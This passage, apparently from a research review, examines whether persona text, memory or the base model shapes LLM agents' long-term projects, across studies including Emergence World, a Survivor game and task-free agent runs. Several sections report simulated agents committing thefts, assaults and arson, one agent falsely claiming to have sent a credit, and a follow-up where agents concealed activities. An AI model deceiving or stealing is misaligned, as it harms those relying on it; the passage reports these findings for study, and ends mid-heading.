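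The line also simplifies the geometry, because positions on it are distances from a centre and don't show direction. Suppose the authoritarian persona shifted an agent's answers in one direction and the authoritarian memory shifted them at a right angle to that. Together, moves of 0.567 and 0.604 would then put the agent √(0.567² + 0.604²) = 0.83 from the centre, fairly close to the donor's 0.898, and persona and memory would be affecting quite different answers. When Alisch and colleagues plotted the agents on the two main dimensions of the battery, the recipients fell between the ordinary agents and the donor, so at least part of the movement was towards the donor. For a study of aims, it would help to know which of the 105 measurements followed the persona and which followed the memory.

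### Restarting the world with exchanged histories

Questionnaire answers may have little to do with what an agent does. The researchers therefore took the saved final state of the run with the authoritarian agent and continued it for another 24 hours in several versions. They changed nothing in one version. In others, they swapped two agents' memory and conversation history but kept their personas, and left the other 49 agents unchanged.

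By then the authoritarian agent had stopped acting. In the unchanged version, it took no actions over 24 hours, while an ordinary agent took 49. When the ordinary agent was given the authoritarian agent's memory and history, it took no actions either. Agents in this world write a short narration before they act or stop, and all 45 of the ordinary agent's narrations after the exchange resembled the authoritarian agent's more than its own from the unchanged version. The authoritarian agent, given the ordinary agent's memory and history, took four actions and made nine reads.

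A base model given a long transcript of an agent doing nothing will probably continue the inactivity, whatever the persona description. Exchanging two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, is more informative. Leonard was in sustained contact with Mary Taylor, and Jacquelynn with Lakesha Steele. In the unchanged version, Jacquelynn's account sent 53 messages addressed to particular agents, all to Lakesha. With Leonard's memory and history, it sent 1,148, of which 37% went to Leonard's former partners and 10% to Lakesha.

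After the exchange, Leonard's account had Jacquelynn's past but kept answering Mary, because it still followed her on the public feed and received her posts. It answered in private messages, as Jacquelynn used to, instead of public posts. Mary had addressed this account 574 times in the unchanged version but never did after the exchange. She wrote 30 times to the account that now carried Leonard's past. Whom Mary addressed depended on which account had Leonard's memory and history, while the platform's list of follows determined what Leonard's old account could read.

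In another version, Leonard and Jacquelynn exchanged personas but kept their pasts. The researchers compared all the transplanted accounts on an index where 0 means an account behaved as it did without a transplant and 1 means it behaved like its donor.

| Behaviour | Memory and history exchanged (4 accounts) | Persona exchanged (2 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Amount of reading | 0.9 | 1.0 |
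| Private messages or public posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Narration before acting | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Expressed traits | 0.53 | −0.05 |

Giving an account a new persona changed its activity about as much as giving it a new past. The new persona had little effect on the medium the account used and did not bring its narration closer to the donor's. The persona may still have influenced wording, since accounts given a new past wrote messages closer to their own earlier style than to the donor's. These averages come from six accounts in one world, and some of the underlying values vary widely.

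The restart also transplants more than the battery test did, because it moves both the memory store and the conversation history, the running transcript of the agent's latest turns. Alisch and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the change came from notes the agent had chosen to keep and how much came from the base model continuing a transcript. This matters for projects because an agent halfway through a piece of work has its recent steps in the transcript, and an aim recorded only there would be lost once the program shortened the transcript.

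Measuring whom an agent writes to, and how, comes closer to tracking its projects than a questionnaire does. But none of the measures would show whether Jacquelynn's account had taken over something Leonard was trying to finish.

### Other persona banks and shortened templates

Alisch and colleagues also replaced all the personas with ones from three sources: PersonaHub, a very large bank of synthetic personas; Anthology, which consists of life stories; and Twin-2K-500, which draws on the answers that 2,058 real people gave to more than 500 survey questions. They ran five worlds with each source, using the same base model and platforms.

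Agents from PersonaHub and Anthology behaved much like the original agents, with about five sustained partners each compared with the originals' 3.2. Agents from Twin-2K-500 had 13, formed larger cliques, and differed more from the original agents on the personality battery. Restricting the original agents to the public feed changed the network to a comparable degree, so changing the platform could affect the network about as much as changing the personas. Changing the base model also altered the networks.

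The Twin-2K-500 template combines several kinds of text, and the researchers removed parts of it step by step. One version left out the psychological test scores, another kept only what the survey participants had written about themselves, and a third kept only demographic facts. The agents' distance from the original group shrank as more text was removed. This may be partly because a base model that has just read a list of test scores can answer a personality questionnaire in line with them. The researchers ran each shortened template only once.

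Two patterns from the original cast did not carry over reliably. Pairs of PersonaHub and Anthology agents were still more likely to last if their expression at first contact was strong and similar, although the effect was not statistically significant for traits. Twin-2K-500 agents did not show this effect. None of the three banks had more recurring pairs than the agents' sociability would predict, but five runs are too few to rule out such an excess, since subsets of five runs from the original ten usually did not show it either.

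### Charismatic and aloof players in a game of Survivor

Experiments that assign agents an objective come closer to studying aims, because the agents must form plans to reach it. In *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, Thudium, Cimini and colleagues put agents into a text version of the television show *Survivor*, with GPT-4 as the base model. Players walk around an island, talk and search for a hidden idol. They vote one player out at the end of each round, and once two remain, the eliminated players choose the winner.

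The architecture extends Smallville's. A persona contains background facts, a type of strategy and scores from 0 to 100 on scales such as passive to assertive. A language model turns the scores into adjectives. At the start of each round, the agent sets goals at three levels of priority. The prompt for this step contains the rules, a summary of the agent, its latest reflections, its goals from the previous two rounds and ratings of how far it achieved them. A goal can therefore last for several rounds, and the prompt includes the persona each time the agent renews the goal.

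To test personas, Thudium and colleagues created a charismatic type with every trait at 100 and an aloof type with every trait at 0, and gave both the same architecture. In games with three players of each type, a charismatic player won 14 of 17 (82%). If the two types were equally good, charismatic players would win at least 14 games about 0.6% of the time. The charismatic players chose conversation three to four times as often as the aloof players, who searched and moved nearly twice as often as the charismatic ones.

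In another 21 games, two charismatic players faced four aloof ones. The charismatic players won seven games, the one third expected by chance. Thudium and colleagues suspect that charm works less well on aloof players, who tend to walk away from conversations. The same persona text led to a different outcome against different players, which is a reason not to infer a persona's strength from an agent's success.

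The choice of actions is the more useful result for studying where aims come from, though it is unsurprising. An agent whose prompt calls it outgoing would be expected to talk, so this report grades the behaviour as implied. The rules gave all players the same final aim, to survive the votes, and the persona changed how they pursued it. Thudium and colleagues compare the two types by wins, placement and kinds of action, which leaves open whether their goals also differed.

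They do follow one player's goal through a different set of games. Akua first aimed to find the idol, then narrowed the search to the jungle or the well, and found it in the deep jungle in a later round. This counts as a project, but the idol was part of the game, and any player could have looked for it. GPT-4's training data also probably included a great deal about the show. Agents quoted its slogan although the prompts never named the show, so some of their strategies may have come from the base model's knowledge of past seasons.

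Personas did not always last through a conversation. Agents instructed to disagree often did so in their first line of dialogue and then drifted towards compromise. The compromises entered their memories, and the agents frequently changed their minds about allies, much as Isabella Rodriguez picked up an interest in English literature in Smallville.

### Editing one word of a description

Changing a single word would be a finer test than setting every trait to its maximum. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for a graduate course, that one word in a personality description can "fundamentally alter how an agent acts, plans, and reflects". The claim introduces an exercise in which students simulate a small café in the Smallville environment. Dolores and Maeve are baristas with matching personalities, and Bernard is their moody manager.

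The main comparison keeps the persona fixed and changes how memories are retrieved. Dolores's retrieval score gets a fourth component, emotional charge, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 for negative memories. Other things being equal, Bernard's harshest criticism scores 0.5 more than his warmest praise and 1.5 more than a neutral remark. This is a large change, since the other three components total at most 3. Students then edit the personality descriptions and system prompts, and discuss whether the prompt or the architecture has more influence.

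The chapter gives no results for either change. It doesn't report the number of runs or compare plans before and after an edit, and its statement about single words is a lesson for students to try out, so as evidence it counts only as a demonstration. A student who saw a striking change would still need several runs with each wording to rule out ordinary variation. The names might also affect the results, because Dolores, Maeve and Bernard are all characters in the television series *Westworld* and the base model might bring in associations with them, as happened with the name Adam Smith in Smallville.

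An experiment on projects could use the same café. Researchers would write several occupations or life stories, assign them to the agents at random before each run, and keep the names, friends and workplaces fixed. As in the matching test, readers would then list each agent's projects without knowing which description it had been given. If Maeve plans a novel in most of the runs that make her an aspiring writer and in hardly any of the others, the description caused the project. If she plans one regardless of her description, the cause is her name, her surroundings or the base model.

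### Persona text as the "dominant" lever

Alisch and colleagues call memory a second locus of an agent's identity, and contrast this with the claim that persona text is the main influence on the behaviour of agents in everyday use. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) make that claim in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. They ran thirteen agents for a week on Moltbook, a site like Reddit whose members are AI agents. Each agent used OpenClaw, a program that loads a folder of text files at the start of a session. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, and another, AGENTS.md, contains its operating rules and memory settings.

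Four agents differed from a control agent only in SOUL.md, the file containing their personality text. Oracle, whose file told it to speak rarely but with surety, averaged 9 words per post or comment. Explainer averaged 261 words, and the control averaged 92. Contrarian used phrases of disagreement at three times the control's rate. Changing the base model or the rules had more moderate effects. Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality text is "the dominant behavioral lever".

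Part of that dominance comes from the experiment's design. An agent told to speak rarely that writes nine words is following an instruction, which is a narrower achievement than developing interests that suit a character. In each of roughly 400 sessions, the researchers also reminded these agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality". They gave no such reminder to the agents in the base-model comparison, which they asked only to engage with the platform. The researchers made the four personalities as different as they could and gave each to only one agent, so the size of the gap depends partly on how extreme the chosen texts were.

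The ranking also changes with the measure. The study's closest measure of an agent's interests is perhaps the number of communities it took part in, which ranged from four to nine across the personalities and from one to eight across the base models.

Wilson and colleagues say their study tests an idea they take from the Smallville paper, that social behaviour arose mainly from memory and reflection rather than the initial prompts. The Smallville ablations never altered a persona, so they do not show that memory and reflection mattered more than the prompts. The comparison of personalities on Moltbook did not involve exchanging memories either.

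The findings on persona and memory conflict less than they appear to, because the studies set the persona at different points in an agent's history. Wilson and colleagues gave each agent its personality before it had any history on the site. Its memories at the end of the week therefore came from acting under that personality, and any influence they had counted as an effect of the persona. Alisch and colleagues changed the persona after the agent had accumulated memories, which isolates the effect the persona text still has when those memories were formed under a different persona.

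Klaus Mueller can illustrate the difference between changing a persona before a run and changing it partway through. If Smallville's designers had made him a botanist before the run, he would have spent two days on plants and filled his memory stream with them. If they had rewritten his seed on the second morning, he would have woken up as a botanist but still had a day's notes on gentrification and a half-finished paper. Judging by the live restarts, he might well have gone back to the library to work on the paper.

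## Experiments that keep the personas and change the language model

If Klaus Mueller's seed description was enough to make him go to the library, he should go there under any capable base model. Researchers can test this by giving several models the same seeds and starting conditions, then comparing what the agents work on. If the projects differ reliably between models, the seed alone does not determine them. Projects that stay the same are harder to interpret, because the rules, the places and the other agents' roles also stay the same, and any of these could be the source of an agent's aim. Models trained on similar human writing may also complete a description of a sociology student in similar ways, so changing the model might have little effect even where the seed left the choice open.

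### Ten roles in five worlds

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for up to 15 days, with the same ten agents in each. The town had more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station. In four of the copies, all ten agents ran on the same base model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed the models, with two agents on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini.

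An agent's seed consists of a name, a profession, some personality traits and a paragraph about its role, which ends with a "north star", or long-term aim. For Genome, the scientist, this is documented proof that agents can move beyond their default patterns. For Flora, the resource strategist, it is an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. Because these aims are written into the seeds, the experiment is better suited to showing how different models pursue a written aim than where unwritten ones come from.

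The role names can mislead. Anchor is called a conflict mediator, but its seed first tells it to "manufacture productive conflict" and lists physical confrontations among the means. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is told to take what it can. So an agent that fights or steals in this town may be acting in character, although the prompt also tells every agent that violence is criminal and theft is illegal.

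All ten agents also receive a long shared prompt, in which the designers call scientific exploration "the richest calling" and ask agents to read the public noticeboard and weigh proposals at the town hall. Each agent's energy falls constantly, and an agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents regularly present their recent achievements to their peers, who vote on who deserves a grant. The town's constitution requires each presentation to link to evidence such as a blog post, a code log or a changed building. Agents in every role therefore need visible work to earn credits, and some projects may result more from this rule than from the seed.

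The prompts soon diverge because the program rebuilds them every turn with the agent's latest memories and relationships, and with a list of core convictions, written by the agent, that override everything else. Each prompt also names the agent's model, so swapping the model changes the prompt itself, and a model might respond to associations with its own name.

### Survival, crime and votes

Crimes in the table below are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post by Emergence AI, the company that ran the study. The other figures come from the paper by Akkil and colleagues. For the mixed world, the company reports 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

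| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals and votes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 or 352 | Highest participation, close to 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok | 0 of 10 | 183 | Few proposals, mostly approved | 0 |
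| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | Proposals, but no votes | 0 |

The Grok agents all died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents lasted up to seven days and, according to Emergence AI, died because they did not take the actions they needed to survive. The GPT-5-mini world is a poor test of the seeds, since the argument assumes a model that can run the agents.

With the seeds held constant, all the agents survived under two models and none survived under two others. This is good evidence that the base model affects how such a society fares, but survival, crime and voting are only loosely connected to individual agents' goals. All ten agents survived in both the Claude and Gemini worlds, although one world had no recorded crimes and the other had hundreds. In the Grok world, every agent's project ended because the agent died.

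The amount of public writing is closer to a record of the agents' work. Agents published 360 blog and noticeboard posts in the mixed world, 281 in the Gemini world and 249 in the Claude world. They published only 18 in the Grok world and 12 in the GPT-5-mini world, so even a complete archive of those posts would contain little about their projects.

### The same role under different models

Comparing roles across worlds requires each agent's log. Akkil and colleagues print the role texts and a few short extracts from the logs, and write that they have released the logs. But a version of the project's GitHub page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, from before the follow-up study lists the data from all five worlds as "coming soon". Unless the company has added the logs since, outsiders cannot list what each role worked on in every world.

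The published material doesn't allow a comparison for Genome, the scientist, because the paper describes no experiment or publication by Genome in any of the five worlds. Genome traded a vote with Flora in the Grok world and falsely claimed to have sent someone a credit in the mixed world.

The extracts allow a partial comparison of Anchor and Flora, because they cover both agents' first day in the Claude and Grok worlds. Under Claude, Flora proposed an "inaction tax" to redistribute credits from stagnant agents, and Anchor proposed that all public research claims must be testable. Both passed. Under Grok, Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor hit back with a call to "punch the complacency out". About an hour later, Flora told Anchor that tax evaders would pay first, then stole Anchor's credits.

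In both worlds Flora pursued something like its north star by going after agents who contributed too little, through legislation in one and robbery in the other. Anchor's battle cry under Grok also echoes its seed, in which complacency is the enemy. That seed lists both town-hall proposals and physical confrontations, and the two models appear to have acted on different items. On this reading, the agents' aims came from the seed and their methods from the base model. The evidence is thin, however, because Akkil and colleagues selected these extracts to illustrate governance and violence, and a theft on the first day is a single action that may have had no purpose beyond getting credits.

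Anchor's rule about testable claims probably came more from the world's constitution than from its role. The constitution in force at the start of every world already required a verifiable artifact for any claim of discovery, while Anchor's seed contains nothing about research standards.

The paper compares how often Kade, the risk researcher, broke rules. Kade broke none in 1,826 actions in the Claude world, while 3.6% of its actions in the Grok world broke them. In the mixed world, where Claude again wrote for Kade, Kade committed three violations in 4,122 actions, all after Flora had burned down its home twice. But Kade's seed calls for wagers, public bets and controversial laws, which can be risky without breaking rules, so the rates do not show whether Kade took fewer risks under Claude or only legal ones.

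The best-documented long project comes from the mixed world. On day 12 Lovely, the community anchor, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, citing four earlier papers by agents in the town, including one by Kade. Lovely also registered four predictions in advance and laid 47 bricks in a monument to agents who had died. Lovely's seed describes it as the city's memory and conscience, so the monument is an implied aim. The statistics are at most an open aim, and the shared prompt's praise of science explains them better than Lovely's role does.

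Lovely and Kade were the only two agents on Claude in that world, so the model may explain their research. Akkil and colleagues would have had to run the same town again with Lovely on a different model to find out.

A change of model can also lead to a new project by changing the agents' situation. In the mixed world, where some agents had died, the survivors spent several days preparing for a new resident called Lux. They approved a proposal to create it, and Kade and Lovely published a letter of welcome, although Lux never appeared. Nobody proposed new residents in the Claude and Gemini worlds, where no agents had died. The aim of repopulating the town need not have been in any seed or typical of any model, because it made sense once seven of ten neighbours were disappearing.

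### Live data and an unstated number of runs

The weather in Emergence World follows New York's, and its agents can read current news and search the internet. Akkil and colleagues gave every world the same schedule of weather and news, but agents who searched for different things read different pages, and any page could have led an agent to start a project. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that live data make it impossible to attribute long-term behaviour cleanly to a single process inside the simulation. Researchers can switch these sources off, which would suit a study of personas better.

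Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and report one representative run for each. They write that the overall character of each world was consistent while the figures varied. This makes the collapse of the Grok world more credible than a single run would. Details such as who wrote which paper are less well supported, since such details varied widely across the repeated runs by Alisch and colleagues. Emergence AI makes no causal claims about the models.

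The company's follow-up, Emergence World 2, ran seven identical worlds with different models for 16 days. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that the researchers also introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. The reported results again concern how the agents behaved under pressure, such as concealing their activities, rather than the work each role took up.

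Another weakness of the mixed world is that each role ran under only one model. Akkil and colleagues find that Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world but only 0.4% in the mixed one, and attribute the drop to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. But the first figure covers all ten roles, while the second covers only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist, so some of the drop could come from the difference in roles. The researchers could remove this problem by running four mixed worlds and reassigning the models each time, so that every role runs once under each model.

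### Rotating models through fixed personas

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) used such a rotation on a simulated social network. Each persona was based on a real agent on Moltbook and consisted of a display name, a short biography and up to five of that agent's posts. Five open-weight models wrote for the agents: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-32B, Gemma-4-31B and Magistral-Small. Unlike in Emergence World, the prompt never named the model.

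To compare two models, the researchers divided 20 personas into two groups of ten. If the first group used gpt-oss and the second used Qwen in one run, the groups swapped models in the next. Each persona therefore ran on both models, alongside the same 19 others. If gpt-oss agents do better in both runs, the reason cannot be that gpt-oss was given the more interesting personas.

The whole study comprises 214 runs:

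- Five models form ten pairs. With two assignments of models and five draws of personas for each pair, this makes 100 runs of 20 agents.
- They also form ten groups of three. With three of the six possible assignments and three draws for each, this makes 90 runs of 30 agents.
- The remaining 24 runs have 40 agents and always use the same four models, without Gemma. They cover 12 of the 24 possible assignments for each of two draws.

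A run lasts 100 steps, and about 30% of the agents act in each step. An active agent sees a list of posts, may read some of them, and then writes a post or a comment. The researchers measured engagement as the number of comments an agent received from others, divided by the number of posts it wrote. To keep any one model from dominating the posts, they temporarily barred its agents from posting if its share of posts rose too far above its share of agents. In test runs without this limit, GLM-4 produced between 74% and 83% of all posts.

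Posts by gpt-oss agents were the most popular. In the two- and three-model runs that included gpt-oss, its agents received on average 1.42 times as many comments as their number would predict. The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss wrote for it and 8.9 when Magistral did.

### How much of the engagement each factor explains

To compare the two influences, Roytburg and Ippolito calculated how much of the variation in comments per post each could account for. Suppose one predicts every agent's engagement from the average for its base model. The share of variation explained is then

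R² = 1 − (variation that remains around the predictions) / (total variation)

A value of 100% would mean that the model alone determines engagement, and 0% would mean that knowing the model does not help predict engagement. The same calculation with an average for each persona gives the persona's share.

| Models in the run | Base model | Persona | Base model, cross-validated | Persona, cross-validated |
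|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 2.5% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 31.6% | −7.0% |

The first two columns overstate the persona's effect because they test the averages on the same agents that produced them. With more than 40 personas and at most five models, the persona averages can fit far more of the chance variation in the data. Cross-validation avoids this by calculating the averages from four fifths of the agents and testing them on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. These figures also compare agents only with others in the same run. The negative value for four models means the persona averages predicted engagement worse than a single average for all agents would have.

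The base model and the persona therefore matter about equally in runs with two models, and Roytburg and Ippolito's conclusion that the model matters more is well supported only for runs with more models. Even in the four-model runs, the persona, the model and the particular run together account for only 41% of the variation.

The rise from 10.2% to 31.7% may also be due more to which models took part than to how many. All 24 four-model runs included both gpt-oss, the most popular model, and Magistral, the least popular, while most of the pairs lacked at least one of them. When the researchers left out every two-model run with GLM-4, the base model's share fell from 10.2% to 2.3%, and when they left out those with Magistral, it rose to 25.2%. In the four-model runs, whether gpt-oss wrote for an agent explains 28.8% of the variation, nearly as much as which of the four models did.

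A persona's share also depends on which personas the experiment includes. Roytburg and Ippolito drew all of theirs from Moltbook, where many accounts write about technology. Wilson and colleagues, who found persona text dominant, deliberately wrote contrasting personalities. Neither share would necessarily carry over to a town with a pharmacist, a painter and a sociology student.

### Popularity and choice of topic

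The number of comments on a post depends on what other agents find worth answering, so it only indirectly measures what the post's author was trying to do. A persona could completely determine what an agent writes about and still have no effect on how many comments the agent gets. In an invented example, one persona always writes about Ferraris and another always writes about the game Roblox, whichever model is used. Both receive 12 comments per post under gpt-oss and 8 under Magistral, so the model explains all of the variation in engagement and the persona explains none.

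Roytburg and Ippolito's analysis of the 145,090 posts and comments points in this direction. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on words, pairs of words and short strings of letters. From a single text, it identified the right model 92% of the time, and 90% of the time for personas it had not met in training, compared with 20% for random guessing among five models. It identified the right persona 33% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random guessing among 43 personas. The text therefore carries clear traces of both the model and the persona.

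Comparing wording makes the model easier to identify, because its habits of phrasing run through everything it writes. When the researchers combined all of an agent's posts and represented their meaning with embeddings, the persona became easier to identify than the model. With one embedding, a classifier identified the persona 83% of the time and the model 79%, and the figures were 76% and 72% with another. With an embedding designed to capture only style, it identified the model 76% of the time and the persona 22%. Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the model shows mainly in style and the persona in topic.

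The division is not clean. The phrases most typical of gpt-oss include "merkle root" and "audit trail", which come from cryptography and record-keeping and, according to the paper, partly reflect topic. Each model wrote for the same range of personas, so differences between the personas are unlikely to explain this preference, and a model can evidently shift a persona's writing towards subjects the model favours.

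Topics are closer to projects than comments or survival are, but an influence on topics is not the same as an influence on projects. The prompt contains old posts by the original Moltbook agent, so a persona's subject is usually stated or implied, and a base model can keep to it by imitation. At the start of each turn, the program also reminds an agent of its latest posts and comments and tells it to take a different angle from its recent activity. That instruction keeps the network from repeating itself, but it also discourages an agent from keeping up a project.

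## What agents do when they are given no persona

Klaus, Jacquelynn and Flora all had a persona in their prompts, whatever else the researchers changed. Removing the persona directly tests whether an agent needs one to pursue a project. If an agent with no occupation, traits or history still takes up a project, something other than a persona can start a project and keep it going. Klaus's seed could still have affected his paper, because projects can have different causes in different agents.

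The test is hard to run cleanly because a base model produces nothing without a prompt. Researchers who remove the persona still have to describe the agent's tools and situation, and that description can itself suggest a goal.

### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from four companies three times each, with a prompt that included "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the program started the next cycle with that note and the earlier messages. The agent could store notes in a persistent memory and write to a human operator, who usually spoke only when the agent asked something. It could not run code. A cycle served as the planning period, much as a day did in Smallville.

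Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns.

- In *systematic production*, the agent sets itself a piece of work, such as designing an algorithm, and develops it over several cycles.
- In *methodological self-inquiry*, it forms hypotheses about its own behaviour and tests them. One Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by writing to the operator. It began by reading its memory instead, so it changed the experiment to predict only the general type of action.
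- In *recursive conceptualization*, it writes philosophy about its own nature. One Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship stays the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and went on to chaos theory and theories of consciousness.

The table counts the runs in each pattern.

| Base model | Systematic production | Methodological self-inquiry | Recursive conceptualization |
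|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

GPT-5, o3 and Opus each repeated one pattern in all three runs, while the other three models did not. Randomly assigning the eighteen labels, three to each model, would give at least three models a matching set only about 1.2% of the time. The repetition is therefore probably not due to chance, provided the labels are sound. Szeider does not mention using independent raters or hiding the models' names from whoever sorted the runs. He also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of each word choice, between 0 and 0.2. Settings this low make a model's runs more alike, although Grok produced three different patterns at a temperature of 0.

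All three GPT-5 agents made things, but one refined a series of designs and another built a system for managing personal knowledge. An observer who knew only that an agent ran on GPT-5 could have predicted the kind of work it would do, but not the subject.

Some of the self-inquiry also counts as a project. The Gemini agent designed its prediction experiment in one cycle, ran it in later ones and then revised it. The Opus agent is a more doubtful case because it kept returning to the question of its own nature without trying to finish anything in particular.

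### An ant colony algorithm with negative pheromones

The best-documented project comes from one of the o3 runs. In the first two cycles, the agent wrote the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration" and chose ant colonies as its subject. Its outline included ant colony optimization, a method for finding good routes through a network. Simulated ants leave a marker called pheromone along their routes, and later ants favour routes with more of it. The pheromone evaporates over time, so little-used routes gradually attract fewer ants.

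In the third to fifth cycles, the agent considered how such algorithms fail and proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It then wrote the idea out as pseudocode, an outline of a program in semi-formal language. The central step divides a route's attraction by

1 + τ^γ

where τ is the amount of negative pheromone on the route and γ sets how strongly that amount repels. A route with no negative pheromone has a divisor of 1 and keeps its full attraction. If γ is 2 and the route has 3 units of negative pheromone, the divisor is 1 + 3² = 10, so the route keeps a tenth of its attraction. The divisor can never be zero, which the agent noted as an advantage.

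The agent spent the sixth and seventh cycles on the mathematics. It reduced the problem to two routes, wrote equations for their average behaviour and derived conditions under which the system would settle. It also connected the idea to reward shaping, a technique that guides a learning program with extra rewards or penalties. On this interpretation, negative pheromone would act as a soft shield against dangerous actions.

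In the eighth and ninth cycles, the agent planned an experiment in a simple grid world and wrote a Python script for it. It could not run the script, so in the tenth cycle it went through the code in writing and predicted that the shielded version would fail less often. It found four bugs, including a missing evaporation step and a possible division by zero, and the run ended with a plan to fix them.

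This is clearly a project, because most cycles built on the previous one. It also produced pseudocode and a script that someone could check, whereas Klaus's paper existed only in statements that he was working on it. But nobody ran the script, so the prediction about failures is untested. Szeider calls the algorithm novel without comparing it with earlier research on ant colony methods.

The agent kept to its subject without a persona. Each new cycle began with the notes and messages from earlier cycles, so the base model was continuing a long text about pheromones. It is harder to explain why the agent first chose ants.

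### The system prompt as a minimal seed

Szeider calls the agents' behaviour unprompted. In the slides for a later lecture, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026), he writes that "whatever emerges comes from the model". However, the prompt instructs the agents to explore. It opens by describing an "autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and later requires the agent to "proactively choose what to explore". The o3 agent's first objective repeats the phrase "continuous exploration".

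The program also passed each cycle's output through a template for reflection and planning. Szeider describes the cycles of reflection and planning in all eighteen runs as spontaneous, but this template probably explains much of their regularity.

The prompt can therefore count as a minimal seed, since it gives the agent an identity and something close to an occupation, which is exploring. On the four grades used for Smallville, exploring is a stated aim and studying some subject is an implied one. Studying ant colonies is an open aim, because the prompt would suit thousands of other subjects equally well. The agents' interest in themselves is also less surprising, because apart from tool instructions, the prompt gives the base model little subject matter beyond the agent's freedom, memory and repeated cycles.

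The operator gave the agents further direction. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the experiment was meant to show what an agent investigates when free to follow its interests. The operator also told it to generate its own goals, approved its definition of emergence and gave it examples. The agent's experiment on itself grew out of this exchange. In the Opus run, the operator criticized a comparison with Gödel's theorems, and the agent turned to scientific theories.

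Conversation explains less of the ant project, because the o3 agents sent an average of only 0.7 messages per run, compared with 7.7 for Opus and 8.3 for Sonnet. All six models received the same prompt, so it cannot explain why GPT-5 and o3 always made things while Opus always wrote philosophy. The base model is the most likely reason for this difference, although some model settings and the operator's replies also varied.

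Some base models will find a subject and work on it for most of ten cycles when they are given a general instruction to explore and a program keeps restarting them. The runs do not show that they would do this without the instruction or the restarts.

The agents' own explanations are weak evidence of why they took up their projects. In a later experiment described in Szeider's slides, agents worked on an impossible task and rated how unpleasant it was on a seven-point scale. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used a tool that claimed to restore their equilibrium but did nothing. If one reassuring message can shift such ratings, an agent's remark that it found an idea exciting should carry little weight.

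### Shorter prompts and idle agents

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, used much shorter prompts: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." They tested ten models for up to 50 turns per run. In 1,800 runs, the agents had folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. Another 750 runs took place in a sandbox with almost no files.

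Agents produced a file or set themselves a task in 18.7% of the runs with records and 16.0% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. In 80.3% of the runs with records, the agent wrote no file and carried on until it reached the turn or time limit, usually rereading the same records. Stating an aim made far more difference than supplying material to work on. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, 86.0% of runs produced something.

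Both studies used Claude Sonnet 4, which allows a rough comparison. All three of Szeider's Sonnet agents spent their cycles studying themselves. With the shorter prompts, Sonnet produced something in 32.2% of the runs with records and 10.7% of those without. Typically, it read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped.

This contrast comes partly from how the studies were designed. Szeider's program started another cycle whatever the agent had written, while Kozachek and Srivastava gave their agents a command for finishing. Kozachek and Srivastava also classified philosophical reflection separately from production, so they might have counted many of Szeider's runs as unproductive.

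Even small changes in wording affected how often agents acted. Kozachek and Srivastava rephrased two of their prompts without changing the meaning and tested them on two small models. Llama-3.1-8B produced something in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the phrasing and the set of records, but any files it wrote were generic filler. With one set of records, the share of runs in which Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction was 60% under the original prompt, 0% under one new wording and 100% under another. A minimal seed can therefore influence whether an agent acts, while the base model largely determines what kind of thing it makes.

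Most of the ten models are small or inexpensive, and none is among the leading models of 2026. A further test replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the newer Sonnet 4.5 and used the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one pending problem in 87% of runs, compared with 3.1% for the other nine models combined. A more capable model may need less direction, although this prompt already implies that something needs doing. Runs of 50 turns with no separate planning periods also give a project little time to develop.

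### A clean computer and an empty island

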